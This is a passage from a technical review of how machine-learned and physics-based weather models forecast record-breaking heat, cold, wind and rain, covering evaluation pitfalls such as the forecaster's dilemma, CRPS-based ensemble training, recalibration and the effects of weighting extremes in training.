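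The learned models also forecast too few records. HRES forecast about as many as HRES-fc0 contained, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. The right number of records could still be in the wrong places, so Zhang and colleagues marked each case as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise, and correlated the forecasts with what happened. They scored HRES against HRES-fc0 and the learned models against ERA5, which is common practice. The preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, gives these correlations for two-day forecasts:

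| Type of record | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Wind | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

HRES did best throughout, and its lead was by far the largest for wind. The learned models also agreed more closely with one another than with ERA5, with correlations between them of 0.60 to 0.64 for heat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models share biases from their common training data. Muting could also make the models agree, because three muted forecasts of the same weather would all exceed the old record only in the most predictable cases.

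### The implicit cap

The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Most of the error was bias in one direction. The models forecast heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

Zhang and colleagues write that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. On this reading, HRES does better because equations of motion contain no such limit. In conference slides, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with small networks trained on inputs between −2 and 2. All the networks fit the training data almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily outside that range.

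That illustration matches the weather results poorly. If the weather models behaved arbitrarily beyond the old record, some should overshoot, but all three fell short in most regions and seasons. A cap on the forecasts would explain the consistent direction, but it can't be a strict cap at the local record, because the learned models do forecast records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with records based on 1979 to 2019. ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records on that grid. In two-day forecasts, GraphCast predicted 3,888, FuXi 4,616 and Pangu-Weather 4,728.

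FuXi's count of heat records fell from 4,616 at a lead time of two days to 1,158 at ten days, and its count of wind records fell from 1,096 to 38. Smoothing explains this drop better than a cap at the largest value in the training data, because that value is the same at both lead times. Pangu-Weather's counts changed much less.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the version of GraphCast adapted for operational use on record-breaking events in the 2020 HRES-fc0 data, and found the same growing bias. This version's extra training on HRES-fc0 had included 2020, so the events were within its training range. A few examples may be too few for a network to learn from, but the bias is hard to explain by extrapolation alone.

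The rate at which the bias grows as records are broken by more is better evidence for a cap. If forecasts stopped exactly at the old record, the shortfall would grow by one degree for every degree above that record. Zhang and colleagues' plots of two-day forecasts show shortfalls of several degrees for heat records broken by 6 °C, which is not far from that rate.

### Scoring only the days that turned out extreme

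One objection to scoring only observed records is the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), which named the problem, explains that with such scoring "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

Even an ideal forecast looks too mild on cases chosen by outcome, and Van Velthoven and colleagues show that this does not depend on a bell curve. Let μ be the average of all outcomes possible given what is known at forecast time, and let Z be the outcome. Over all outcomes, the expected error μ − Z is zero. If only outcomes above a threshold u count, the expected error becomes

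μ − E[ Z | Z > u ] < 0

because the selection has removed the lower outcomes that balanced the higher ones. Raising u removes more of the lower outcomes, so the apparent underprediction grows or stays the same. The forecast itself has not changed. This result applies to one forecast situation at a time. A real plot pools many places and days, and its exact shape can differ.

The two-day forecasts in the same study show false alarms, which a test limited to observed records leaves out. The table scores each model against its own reference data for what happened, as Zhang and colleagues did. Recall is the share of observed records that the model forecast, and precision is the share of its forecast records that occurred.

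| Type of record | HRES recall | GraphCast recall | HRES precision | GraphCast precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 68% | 34% | 44% | 74% |
| Cold | 46% | 32% | 61% | 66% |
| Wind | 43% | 22% | 50% | 62% |

HRES correctly forecast twice as many of the heat records as GraphCast did, but more than half of its record forecasts were false alarms, compared with about a quarter of GraphCast's. An average error taken over observed records reflects the records each model missed but not its false alarms.

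Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two main replies. The first uses precision-recall curves. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by a common amount and recalculated both measures each time:

scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts

With a gain of 1, for example, every forecast rises by one standard deviation, so the model predicts more records, including more of those that actually occur, but also raises more false alarms. Varying the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 produces a curve of precision against recall. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall, for all three kinds of record and at every lead time tested. The advantage of HRES therefore doesn't come only from forecasting records more often.

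In their other reply, Zhang and colleagues chose cases by forecast, which avoids the dilemma. They took the cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record. There were far fewer of these, but HRES still had smaller errors. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends a similar approach, grouping the cases by what the forecaster predicted and then averaging the outcomes in each group.

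This second reply is weaker than it seems. If HRES has any information that GraphCast lacks, then selecting cases where HRES also forecast a record selects cases where the outcome tends to be higher than GraphCast's forecast. The result may also depend on the models and data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test on two-day wind forecasts, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but the results were mixed when measured against HRES-fc0.

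The main test also selects and scores its heat records in a way that favours HRES. It uses ERA5 to select the events, which tends to pick cases where ERA5 happens to run hot. It then scores the learned models against those same high values, but scores HRES against HRES-fc0, in which Zhang and colleagues found the same events to be slightly milder. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data, the two-day error of HRES was 0.87 °C under this arrangement and 1.16 °C when HRES-fc0 was used to both select and score the records. The learned models had errors of 1.42 to 1.48 °C when ERA5 was used for both. The imbalance thus accounts for about half of the gap in that comparison, but HRES still has the smaller error without it.

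### One physical run against an estimated mean

The other objection is that HRES simulates one possible course of the weather without smoothing out its peaks, while the learned models estimate an average over possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* argues that comparing the two mistakes a difference in the type of forecast for a difference in quality.

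A short calculation, which does not come from any of these studies, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the weather anomaly and the forecast both follow bell curves, and that the anomaly has a standard deviation of 1. Let the forecast have standard deviation s and correlation c with the outcome. When the outcome is y, the forecast averages c·s·y and scatters around that value with variance s²(1 − c²). The root-mean-square error at that outcome is therefore

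√[ (1 − c·s)²·y² + s²·(1 − c²) ]

and over all outcomes it is √(1 + s² − 2·c·s).

An unshrunk forecast, representing HRES, varies as much as the weather does (c = 0.95, s = 1). A mean-type forecast, representing a learned model, is slightly more informative but varies less than the weather does (c = s = 0.955).

| Outcome | Unshrunk: average forecast | Unshrunk: error | Mean-type: average forecast | Mean-type: error |
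|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weather | 0 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.297 |
| y = 2 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 1.82 | 0.33 |
| y = 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 2.74 | 0.39 |
| y = 4 | 3.80 | 0.37 | 3.65 | 0.45 |

The mean-type forecast is more accurate over all weather but less accurate on extremes. The ranking changes at about y = 1.8, well below most records. Its bias grows linearly, by about 0.09 per unit of y. The mean-type forecast also predicts too few extremes, exceeding 3.5 only about half as often as the weather does. Similarly, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather forecast 50 to 61% as many heat records as ERA5 contained.

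Each forecast in the example follows the same rule at every value of y, so neither has trouble extrapolating. Muting alone can therefore produce a reversed ranking, a bias that grows linearly and a shortage of forecast records.

The example also shows why a score on observed extremes is a poor target for developers. Stretching the unshrunk forecast by 5% cuts its error at y = 4 from 0.37 to 0.33. But its error over all weather rises from 0.316 to 0.328, and the stretched forecast exceeds 4 about twice as often as the weather does.

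Zhang and colleagues accept that single-forecast models estimate a mean and smooth out sharp peaks. They argue that learned ensembles probably have similar trouble with records because they train on the same ERA5 data. Later tests on record heat contradict that prediction. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, was more hopeful about ensembles when Tandon interviewed him for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026). He said that models that produce several possible outcomes are more likely to capture a record.

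If warnings are based on a single forecast, one that stays below the warning level triggers no warning, whether the network could not extrapolate or averaged the peak away. KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) reports the researchers' advice to run physics-based and AI models in parallel, which is sensible under either explanation. But the two causes need different remedies. Statistical correction or an ensemble can recover a peak weakened by averaging, whereas a network that cannot extrapolate would need new examples or a different design.

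### What muting does not explain

The strongest evidence that muting isn't the whole explanation is that the gap was widest at short lead times. A forecast for tomorrow is nearly certain, so averaging over possible outcomes mutes it very little. If an unshrunk forecast and a mean-type forecast both have a correlation of 0.99 with the outcome, their errors at y = 4 are 0.15 and 0.16. If the correlation is 0.9, the errors are 0.59 and 0.86. Muting by itself should therefore make the gap grow over the first several days, but Zhang and colleagues found that it shrank.

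The learned models' better accuracy at longer lead times could explain part of the narrowing, because it would offset some of their muting. It would not explain why the gap was already large at the start. HRES may have an unfair advantage in the first day or two, because HRES-fc0 comes from the same forecasting system and can share its errors over that period. Zhang and colleagues argue that the test works against HRES in another respect, because the starting states from ERA5 draw on observations up to nine hours after the nominal start time, compared with three hours for HRES.

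The example also doesn't explain why the bias is so steep. In it, breaking a record by an extra 6 °C would add only about half a degree to the shortfall, much less than the plots show. But the predictability of real weather varies, and the records broken by the widest margins may include many that were hard to forecast. With a correlation of 0.8, the same 6 °C would add about 2 °C, which is closer to the results. A correlation that low would be surprising for temperature two days ahead, though.

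Muting should not worsen precision-recall curves either, at least in a simple case. Multiplying every forecast at one location by 0.9 leaves their order unchanged, and moving the threshold undoes the effect. In the bell-curve example, the mean-type forecast would have the better curve because it has the higher correlation. In practice, HRES had the better curve when each model was scored against its own data, so its forecasts seem to have contained more information about records. Van Velthoven and colleagues weaken this evidence by finding that, for heat and cold, which model led depended on the verification data.

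The result for wind is more robust. In two-day forecasts, the three learned models had errors of 0.57 to 0.63 metres per second over all wind speeds in ERA5, compared with 0.65 for HRES. On observed wind records, the learned models had errors of 1.50 to 1.60, compared with 1.35 for HRES. HRES also had the smallest error on observed wind records in every other combination of data used to select and score them. Muting could still explain the learned models' larger errors on records, since strong winds often cover small areas and are easy to smooth away.

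*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* summarises a further test, in which Zhang took part, that tried to separate muting from a lack of information. It covered record heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES and operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora started from the same ECMWF analyses, which were also used to check the forecasts. When only observed records were counted, HRES again performed best. When all cases were counted and a statistical correction turned each forecast into probabilities, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times on a squared-error score that gives extra weight to extremes and also counts false alarms.

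In that test, the learned models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. According to the analysis, the differences in ranking came mainly from miscalibration, meaning forecast values that were systematically too high or too low, and less from how well the models distinguished record days from other days. This supports muting as the main reason the learned models did poorly beyond the first few days.

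The advantage of HRES at short lead times remains unexplained. It could come from the learned models' failure to extrapolate, from the finer grid of HRES, or from errors that HRES shares with the analysis. Checking the forecasts against weather stations would reduce the effect of shared errors, but isolating the effect of extrapolation would require training a model with extreme events removed from its data.

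## Does forecasting a range of outcomes instead of one remove the shortfall?

Forecasting a range of outcomes largely removes the shortfall for record heat. In the most thorough test so far, two learned ensembles gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The size of their advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against, and there is much less evidence on wind, rain and tropical cyclones.

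### How GenCast turns noise into weather

GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) is a diffusion model trained to remove random noise from ERA5 weather states, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in stages until a complete global weather state remains. This state is the forecast for 12 hours ahead, and 30 of these 12-hour steps make a 15-day forecast. Repeating the process with different noise produces an ensemble of different forecasts.

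GenCast's forecasts are not muted, even though its noise-removal training also minimises squared error, because the noisy input contains traces of one particular outcome. Take the earlier example with a 90% chance of 30 °C and a 10% chance of 40 °C, and suppose the noisy value is 38 °C. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 °C, either outcome could have produced that value, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 32.7 °C. Once the standard deviation falls to 2 °C, the same value almost certainly came from 40 °C, and the best estimate rises to 39.95 °C. The forecast therefore settles on one outcome instead of the average as the noise shrinks. With an accurate network, about one forecast in ten ends at 40 °C.

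Price and colleagues found that GenCast's individual forecasts had about as much fine detail as ERA5, even 15 days ahead. The average of 50 GenCast forecasts was blurry, much like a GraphCast forecast. GenCast also had very little bias in wind speed, whereas GraphCast's winds were much too weak.

An ensemble does not have these advantages if its members come from a model trained on squared error. Price and colleagues also ran GraphCast from many slightly different starting states. That ensemble was consistently overconfident and beat the IFS ensemble on only 27% of targets.

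### Training on the CRPS

Other learned ensembles train directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, the score is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term on the right is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second lowers the score as the forecast's spread increases. A lower score is better. A forecast of a single value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

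The table applies the formula to the same temperature example:

| Forecast | CRPS if 30 °C occurs | CRPS if 40 °C occurs | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 °C for certain (the mean) | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 30 °C for certain (the median) | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% chance of 40 °C, otherwise 30 °C | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20% chance of 40 °C, otherwise 30 °C | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

The forecast with the true probabilities has the lowest expected score, so exaggerating the risk does not help. Doubling the forecast probability of the heatwave worsens the expected score as much as leaving the heatwave out.

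However, including a rare outcome in the forecast improves the score only slightly. Leaving out the heatwave worsens the expected score by 11% when its true chance is 10%, but by only 1% when its true chance is 1%. Training on the CRPS removes the pull towards the average, but rare events still have little influence on the total loss. Giving the tail extra weight in the loss would increase that influence.

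Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used the CRPS to train FGN, which Google released as WeatherNext 2. For each training case the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the loss at each point is

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first two terms alone would push both forecasts towards the median. The last term rewards them for differing.

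The two forecasts differ because FGN receives 32 random numbers at each step, which alter calculations throughout the network. The same numbers apply to the whole globe, so neighbouring places vary together. This helps FGN produce realistic weather maps even though the loss scores every location separately. FGN needs only one pass through the network per step and produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast. ECMWF's AIFS ENS also trains on a form of the CRPS, but its random input varies from place to place.

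FGN combines four separately trained networks to represent uncertainty from limited data. The five FourCastNet networks all wrongly showed Hurricane Lee weakening, which suggests that combining networks may not help with events missing from the data altogether.

### Why a random draw is not muted

The bell-curve example from earlier shows what sampling changes. The weather anomaly has a variance of 1, and an ideal conditional-mean forecast has a variance of r², where r is its correlation with the outcome. An ideal ensemble member adds a random departure from that mean, with the variance that the starting state leaves undetermined:

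Var(member) = r² + (1 − r²) = 1

Unlike the conditional mean, each ensemble member varies as much as the weather does and exceeds any threshold as often. A single member is less accurate than the mean, but together the members give the probability of an extreme.

These probabilities can be useful even when low. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave exceeds 5%. For heat that occurs about once in seven years, Price and colleagues found that GenCast's one-day forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as the IFS ensemble's to a user with that cost ratio.

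### A test on record heat in 2022

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues published *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, the first large test of learned ensembles on record heat. They compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, which they call WeatherGen, with the IFS ensemble. They tested forecasts of temperature two metres above land throughout 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and HRES-fc0 served as the record of what happened.

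A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, calendar month and hour of the day. Because the hour had to match, an unusually hot night could be a record. Wessel and colleagues fixed these thresholds in advance and scored every forecast, including those for days without a record. Scoring every forecast avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because false alarms also count against a model.

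The main measure for records was the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if one occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a record a 20% chance scores 0.64 if the record occurs and 0.04 if it does not.

Weather services usually correct an ensemble statistically before issuing forecasts, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected IFS ensemble. They replaced the raw ensemble with a bell curve:

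mean = a + b · (ensemble mean) + seasonal terms

variance = γ + δ · (ensemble variance)

The correction uses coefficients fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid cell and lead time. It can remove a consistent bias and widen an ensemble whose members are too alike.

The table gives results for forecasts 72 hours ahead, except for the share of missed records, which covers all lead times:

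| | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | Corrected IFS | Raw IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on raw IFS: CRPS, all weather | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Improvement on raw IFS: Brier score, hottest 10% | 23% | 16% | 11% | – |
| Improvement on raw IFS: Brier score, record heat | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Share of records hotter than every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
| Observed records divided by number forecast | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

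Both learned ensembles beat the raw IFS ensemble by a statistically significant margin at every lead time and threshold. They also beat the corrected version in 279 of 280 comparisons. For extremes in the hottest 1%, their advantage over the raw ensemble fell from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14 and 18% at five days.

Statistical correction alone accounted for more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement on records, so much of the raw ensemble's error was systematic and could be reduced with a simple formula. The ensemble's forecasts were too similar, especially at short lead times, and actual temperatures were above all of them far more often than below all of them.

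Even an ideal ensemble would miss some records, because counting only observed records selects days that tended to be hotter than expected. Across all weather, an outcome has a 2% chance of exceeding every member of an ideal 50-member ensemble. In the bell-curve example, this chance rises to about 11% for outcomes three standard deviations above normal if r is 0.95, and to about 18% if r is 0.9. The learned ensembles miss records at roughly these rates, while the raw IFS ensemble's miss rate is well above them.

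The corrected IFS ensemble missed the fewest records, but only because it forecast about 39% more than occurred. The learned ensembles were well calibrated (WeatherNext 2 forecast only about 3% too many records) and gave realistic probabilities for how far temperatures would exceed the old record.

For the July 2022 heatwave in London, all the models gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. Twelve hours ahead, every member of the IFS ensemble was too cool, but the learned ensembles, especially GenCast, gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed value. In Brussels, the learned models' early forecasts were too hot, even though the day set a record there.

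The advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by more than 30% in Asia, but by only 9 to 12% in Australia and the southern extratropics, where GenCast improved it by 1 to 2%. Regional results from a single year depend heavily on a few heatwaves, so they are weak evidence of where learned models will do best in future.

### Two versions of the truth

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, using the same thresholds for both. Only 317,268 records were in both, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of the HRES-fc0 records, although many of the unmatched records were on similar days in nearby grid cells.

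Part of the reason is that HRES-fc0 is warmer than ERA5 in some regions and cooler in others. HRES-fc0 also has a finer grid, which represents mountains and coastlines in more detail. A difference of half a degree hardly affects an average score, but it can change whether a day counts as a record.

The ranking changed with the data used to check the forecasts. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles still had better Brier scores for records than the IFS ensemble in forecasts 84 hours ahead, which were for noon UTC, but the IFS ensemble did better in forecasts 72 hours ahead, which were for midnight UTC. Most of the learned models' losses came from records that appeared only in HRES-fc0. The learned models had given these records higher probabilities than the IFS ensemble had, and those forecasts counted as false alarms when checked against ERA5.

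Both learned ensembles had received extra training on HRES-fc0, so they had learned its local temperature patterns. In a test on 2020 data, an earlier version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble on records when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. Some of each model's advantage therefore comes from matching the data used to score it.

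Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 use station measurements. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. Compared with the raw IFS ensemble, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS ensemble. The learned ensembles therefore still do better than the raw IFS ensemble, but by less than when the forecasts are checked against HRES-fc0. All the ensembles miss more records in the station comparison, probably in part because a thermometer measures one point and a forecast gives the average for a grid cell.

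Wessel and colleagues also estimated what the scores would be if the disagreements between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 were random errors. Under that assumption, the learned ensembles scored better whichever dataset served as the truth. The station results are stronger evidence, because many of the disagreements are systematic, particularly in mountains, and the method becomes unreliable for some of the rarest events.

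### Do learned ensembles share the extrapolation problem?

The 2022 results count against what Zhang and colleagues expected, which was that learned ensembles would have the same trouble with records as single forecasts. In particular, they count against a cap on forecasts near the local record, which would make a model predict too few records and understate their intensity. WeatherNext 2 did neither, and the early forecasts for Brussels even went too far above the old record.

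The results do not show that learned ensembles can extrapolate beyond all of their training data. Translocation could explain their success on local records. Some records may also have had precedents at the same place, because the extra training on HRES-fc0 included years after 2017. Wessel and colleagues accept that their models may have limits in extrapolation, and conclude only that these limits do not currently make forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

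The two studies also used different physics-based models for comparison. Zhang and colleagues used HRES, while Wessel and colleagues used the IFS ensemble, which in 2022 had a grid spacing of 0.2 degrees, twice that of HRES. ECMWF halved the ensemble's grid spacing in mid-2023, so the current version may do better, particularly in mountains. WeatherNext 2 may also have had a small advantage, because Alet and colleagues used 2022 as the validation year when designing FGN.

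The main test also covered only one variable, temperature, in one year. Temperature varies smoothly over large areas. A single year provides hundreds of thousands of local heat records, but a few large heatwaves account for many of them. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned ensembles can forecast unprecedented rain or tropical cyclones.

### Recalibrating a single forecast

Statistical correction can also turn single forecasts into probabilities. This helps separate muting, which recalibration can correct, from missing information, which it cannot.

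In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score called the potential CRPS. For each grid point, they took a year of forecasts and outcomes and replaced every forecast with a probability distribution, requiring only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. The potential CRPS is the lowest average CRPS that any set of distributions meeting this condition can achieve.

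The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so muting them without changing their order does not affect it. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Gneiting and colleagues made forecasts of the mean, the median and the 90th percentile from the same information. The root-mean-square errors were 7.58, 7.75 and 12.46, but all three had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

With real weather in 2020, the operational version of GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for temperature, wind and sea-level pressure at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. Both models started from ECMWF's analysis and were scored against it. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on wind and pressure but not on temperature. These results cover all weather, not only extremes.

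Biegert, Allen and colleagues extended the method to extremes in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. Their score counts only the part of the CRPS above a threshold t:

∫ from t to ∞ of ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

Both false alarms and missed extremes raise this score. After recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of every kind tested, including wind and rain, at every lead time. But Biegert and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 for the main results and averaged all forecasts onto a 1.5-degree grid, about 170 km at the equator. The averaging may remove some of the benefit of HRES's finer grid, especially for wind and rain.

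This method cannot forecast new records in practice, because it builds its distributions only from outcomes in the data used to fit them. When Biegert and colleagues fitted it to 2020, those data already included the records. If forecasters fitted it to earlier years, it would give any new record a probability of zero, so every model would get the same score on records. A bell curve avoids this problem because it extends beyond past data, but its shape is an assumption. In the 2022 heat test, that assumption probably contributed to the corrected IFS ensemble's excess of record forecasts.

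The results at short lead times seem contradictory. Recalibrated HRES forecasts did best at these lead times in the follow-up test on record heat, cold and wind in 2022, but the learned ensembles also had their largest advantage over the IFS ensemble there. The raw IFS ensemble's coarser grid and lack of spread could explain much of the apparent contradiction. Comparing learned ensembles directly with recalibrated HRES forecasts, and checking both against weather stations, would help resolve it.

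### Wind, rain and tropical cyclones

Messori and colleagues describe GenCast's good results on strong winds, and also very large ensembles from another type of learned model. These ensembles matched the reliability of ECMWF's index of extreme weather but were 12 to 18 hours behind the IFS ensemble on overall scores.

Alet and colleagues found that FGN predicted tropical cyclone tracks significantly better than GenCast, but better track forecasts do not imply better intensity forecasts. Sampling should help with intensity when the training data contain similar cyclones, because it avoids averaging over a storm's possible positions, which would weaken the storm. Sampling alone cannot supply examples of cyclones stronger than those in the data.

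Rain is harder to assess because its location is uncertain and ERA5 represents it poorly, so Price and colleagues left it out of GenCast's main results. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) proposes comparing single forecasts by treating the values at neighbouring grid points as members of an ensemble, which gives some credit to a storm forecast slightly in the wrong place. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) recalibrates GenCast, FGN and IFS forecasts for Africa. Recalibrating the ensemble average worked better than using the full ensemble, which suggests that the spread of the members added little usable information about rain there.

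Forecasting a range of outcomes also cannot correct errors in the training data. ECMWF's learned ensemble was trained in a way that did not favour the average, but it still produced far too little heavy rain until researchers retrained it on satellite data.

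## What happens when extreme events are given more weight in training?

Training on the CRPS removes the pull towards the average, but rare events still make up only a tiny part of the loss. One remedy is to give them more weight by multiplying the loss by a larger number when the weather is extreme. If the weight depends on how the weather turned out, the model learns to exaggerate the risk of extremes. A weight based only on the starting state avoids this bias.

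### Weighting by outcome and weighting by starting state

Suppose that training multiplies each squared error by a weight w, which may depend on the outcome Y. For a given starting state x, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is

f = E[ w·Y | x ] / E[ w | x ]

In the earlier example, with a 90% chance of 30 °C and a 10% chance of 40 °C, the best forecast with equal weights is 31 °C. If errors count five times as much when 40 °C occurs, the best forecast rises to 33.6 °C. That is 3.6 °C above the likely outcome instead of 1 °C, although the weather has not changed. In effect, the weight multiplies the odds of the heatwave by five, which turns a 10% chance into 36%.

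Such a weight offsets some of the muting, but it also biases forecasts on ordinary days. In the bell-curve example, suppose the weight is e^(kY), which grows with the temperature anomaly Y. Every forecast then rises by the same amount, k(1 − r²). With k = 1 and r = 0.8, an anomaly of 3 has about 20 times the weight of a normal day, and every forecast is 0.36 too warm. The forecast exceeds 3 about 36% as often as the weather does, up from 7% without the weight. It still varies less than the weather, because a constant shift adds no variation.

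The shift depends on how much remains uncertain. With r = 0.99 the shift is only 0.02, so outcome weights should distort a single six-hour step much less than a forecast several days ahead. But a model that feeds its forecasts back in as input applies the distortion again at each step, so small biases could build up.

A weight that depends only on the starting state has no such effect. It is the same for every outcome that could follow from x, so it cancels from the formula and leaves the conditional mean. A network with unlimited data and capacity would learn the same forecasts with or without it. In a real network, the weight shifts training towards the chosen situations. A developer could, for example, give more weight to starting states that already contain a strong cyclone, but the forecasts would still be muted because the target would still be an average. In the earlier example where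 the most extreme 0.1% of cases contribute about 1% of the loss, a further weight of ten raises their share to 9%.

### Oversampling rare events

Developers can also change how often the network trains on extreme cases. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, show that this follows the same logic. If a dataset keeps a case with probability a(y), depending on the outcome y, an ideal generative model learns the distribution

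p_train(y | x) = a(y) · p(y | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Keeping every rainy case and one in five dry ones turns a 10% chance of rain into 36%, exactly as a weight of five does. If selection depends only on the starting state, the model's target stays correct.

Researchers often select cases for nowcasting (forecasting rain over the next few hours) datasets based on observed rain. Metzl and colleagues tested the effect of this selection with a diffusion model that predicts radar echoes over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead from satellite images. They trained it once on a rain-rich dataset and once on a uniform sample of the same size, then tested both versions on both kinds of data.

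The version trained on rain-rich data forecast more rain, but the increase was smaller than theory predicts for an ideal model. It was more skilful at forecasting rain but somewhat less well calibrated. The choice of test data mattered more. On the rain-rich test set, both versions seemed to forecast too little rain, while on the uniform set both forecast too much light rain. A developer using the rain-rich set would therefore have corrected the model in the wrong direction.

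This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and it is harder to notice when the training data are selected in the same way as the test data. An ideal model trained on rain-rich cases would appear perfectly calibrated on similarly selected test cases. Developers can undo the selection by weighting each test case by 1/a(y), but only if every case had a known chance of inclusion. They therefore can't use this correction on collections such as SEVIR, a widely used set of storm cases.

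### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Outcome weights distort forecast probabilities as well as single forecasts. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* by statistically correcting the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble. They forecast wind 48 hours ahead at 124 British weather stations and multiplied the CRPS by a weight that rose with the observed wind, reaching its maximum of 1 at roughly the strongest 10% of winds.

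On the windiest days, the CRPS improved by 26% compared with ordinary training. Over all days, however, the model predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for them was 18% worse. The weighted loss did not reveal this problem, as it was 9.5% lower on the test data.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by attaching the weight to values on the forecast scale instead of to outcomes:

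twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) · ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

This is the CRPS with a weight w(z) inside the integral. Biegert and colleagues compared models on extremes using the version in which w(z) is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it. Loveday and Hertneky give the example of a 40 °C threshold for users whose decisions depend on temperatures above that level. False alarms still make the score worse.

The table applies three scores to the temperature example, in which the true chance of 40 °C is 10%. The outcome-weighted score multiplies the CRPS by five whenever 40 °C occurs, and the threshold-weighted score counts only temperatures above 35 °C.

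| Forecast chance of 40 °C | Expected CRPS | Outcome-weighted CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.45 |
| 36% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.79 |

The outcome-weighted score is lowest for the exaggerated forecast, while the other two are lowest for the true probability. A threshold weight, like a weight on the starting state, therefore leaves the ideal forecast unchanged and makes a difference only when the model cannot reach it.

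### The trade-off between the tail and the rest

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues also trained their wind correction on the threshold-weighted CRPS alone. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of wind speed, that score improved by about 1.3% on average, but the ordinary CRPS worsened by about 3 to 4%. Their correction assumes a fixed shape for the distribution and adjusts it with a few coefficients, so improving the fit in the tail worsened it for common winds.

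A combination of the two scores gave a better balance:

loss = CRPS + γ · twCRPS

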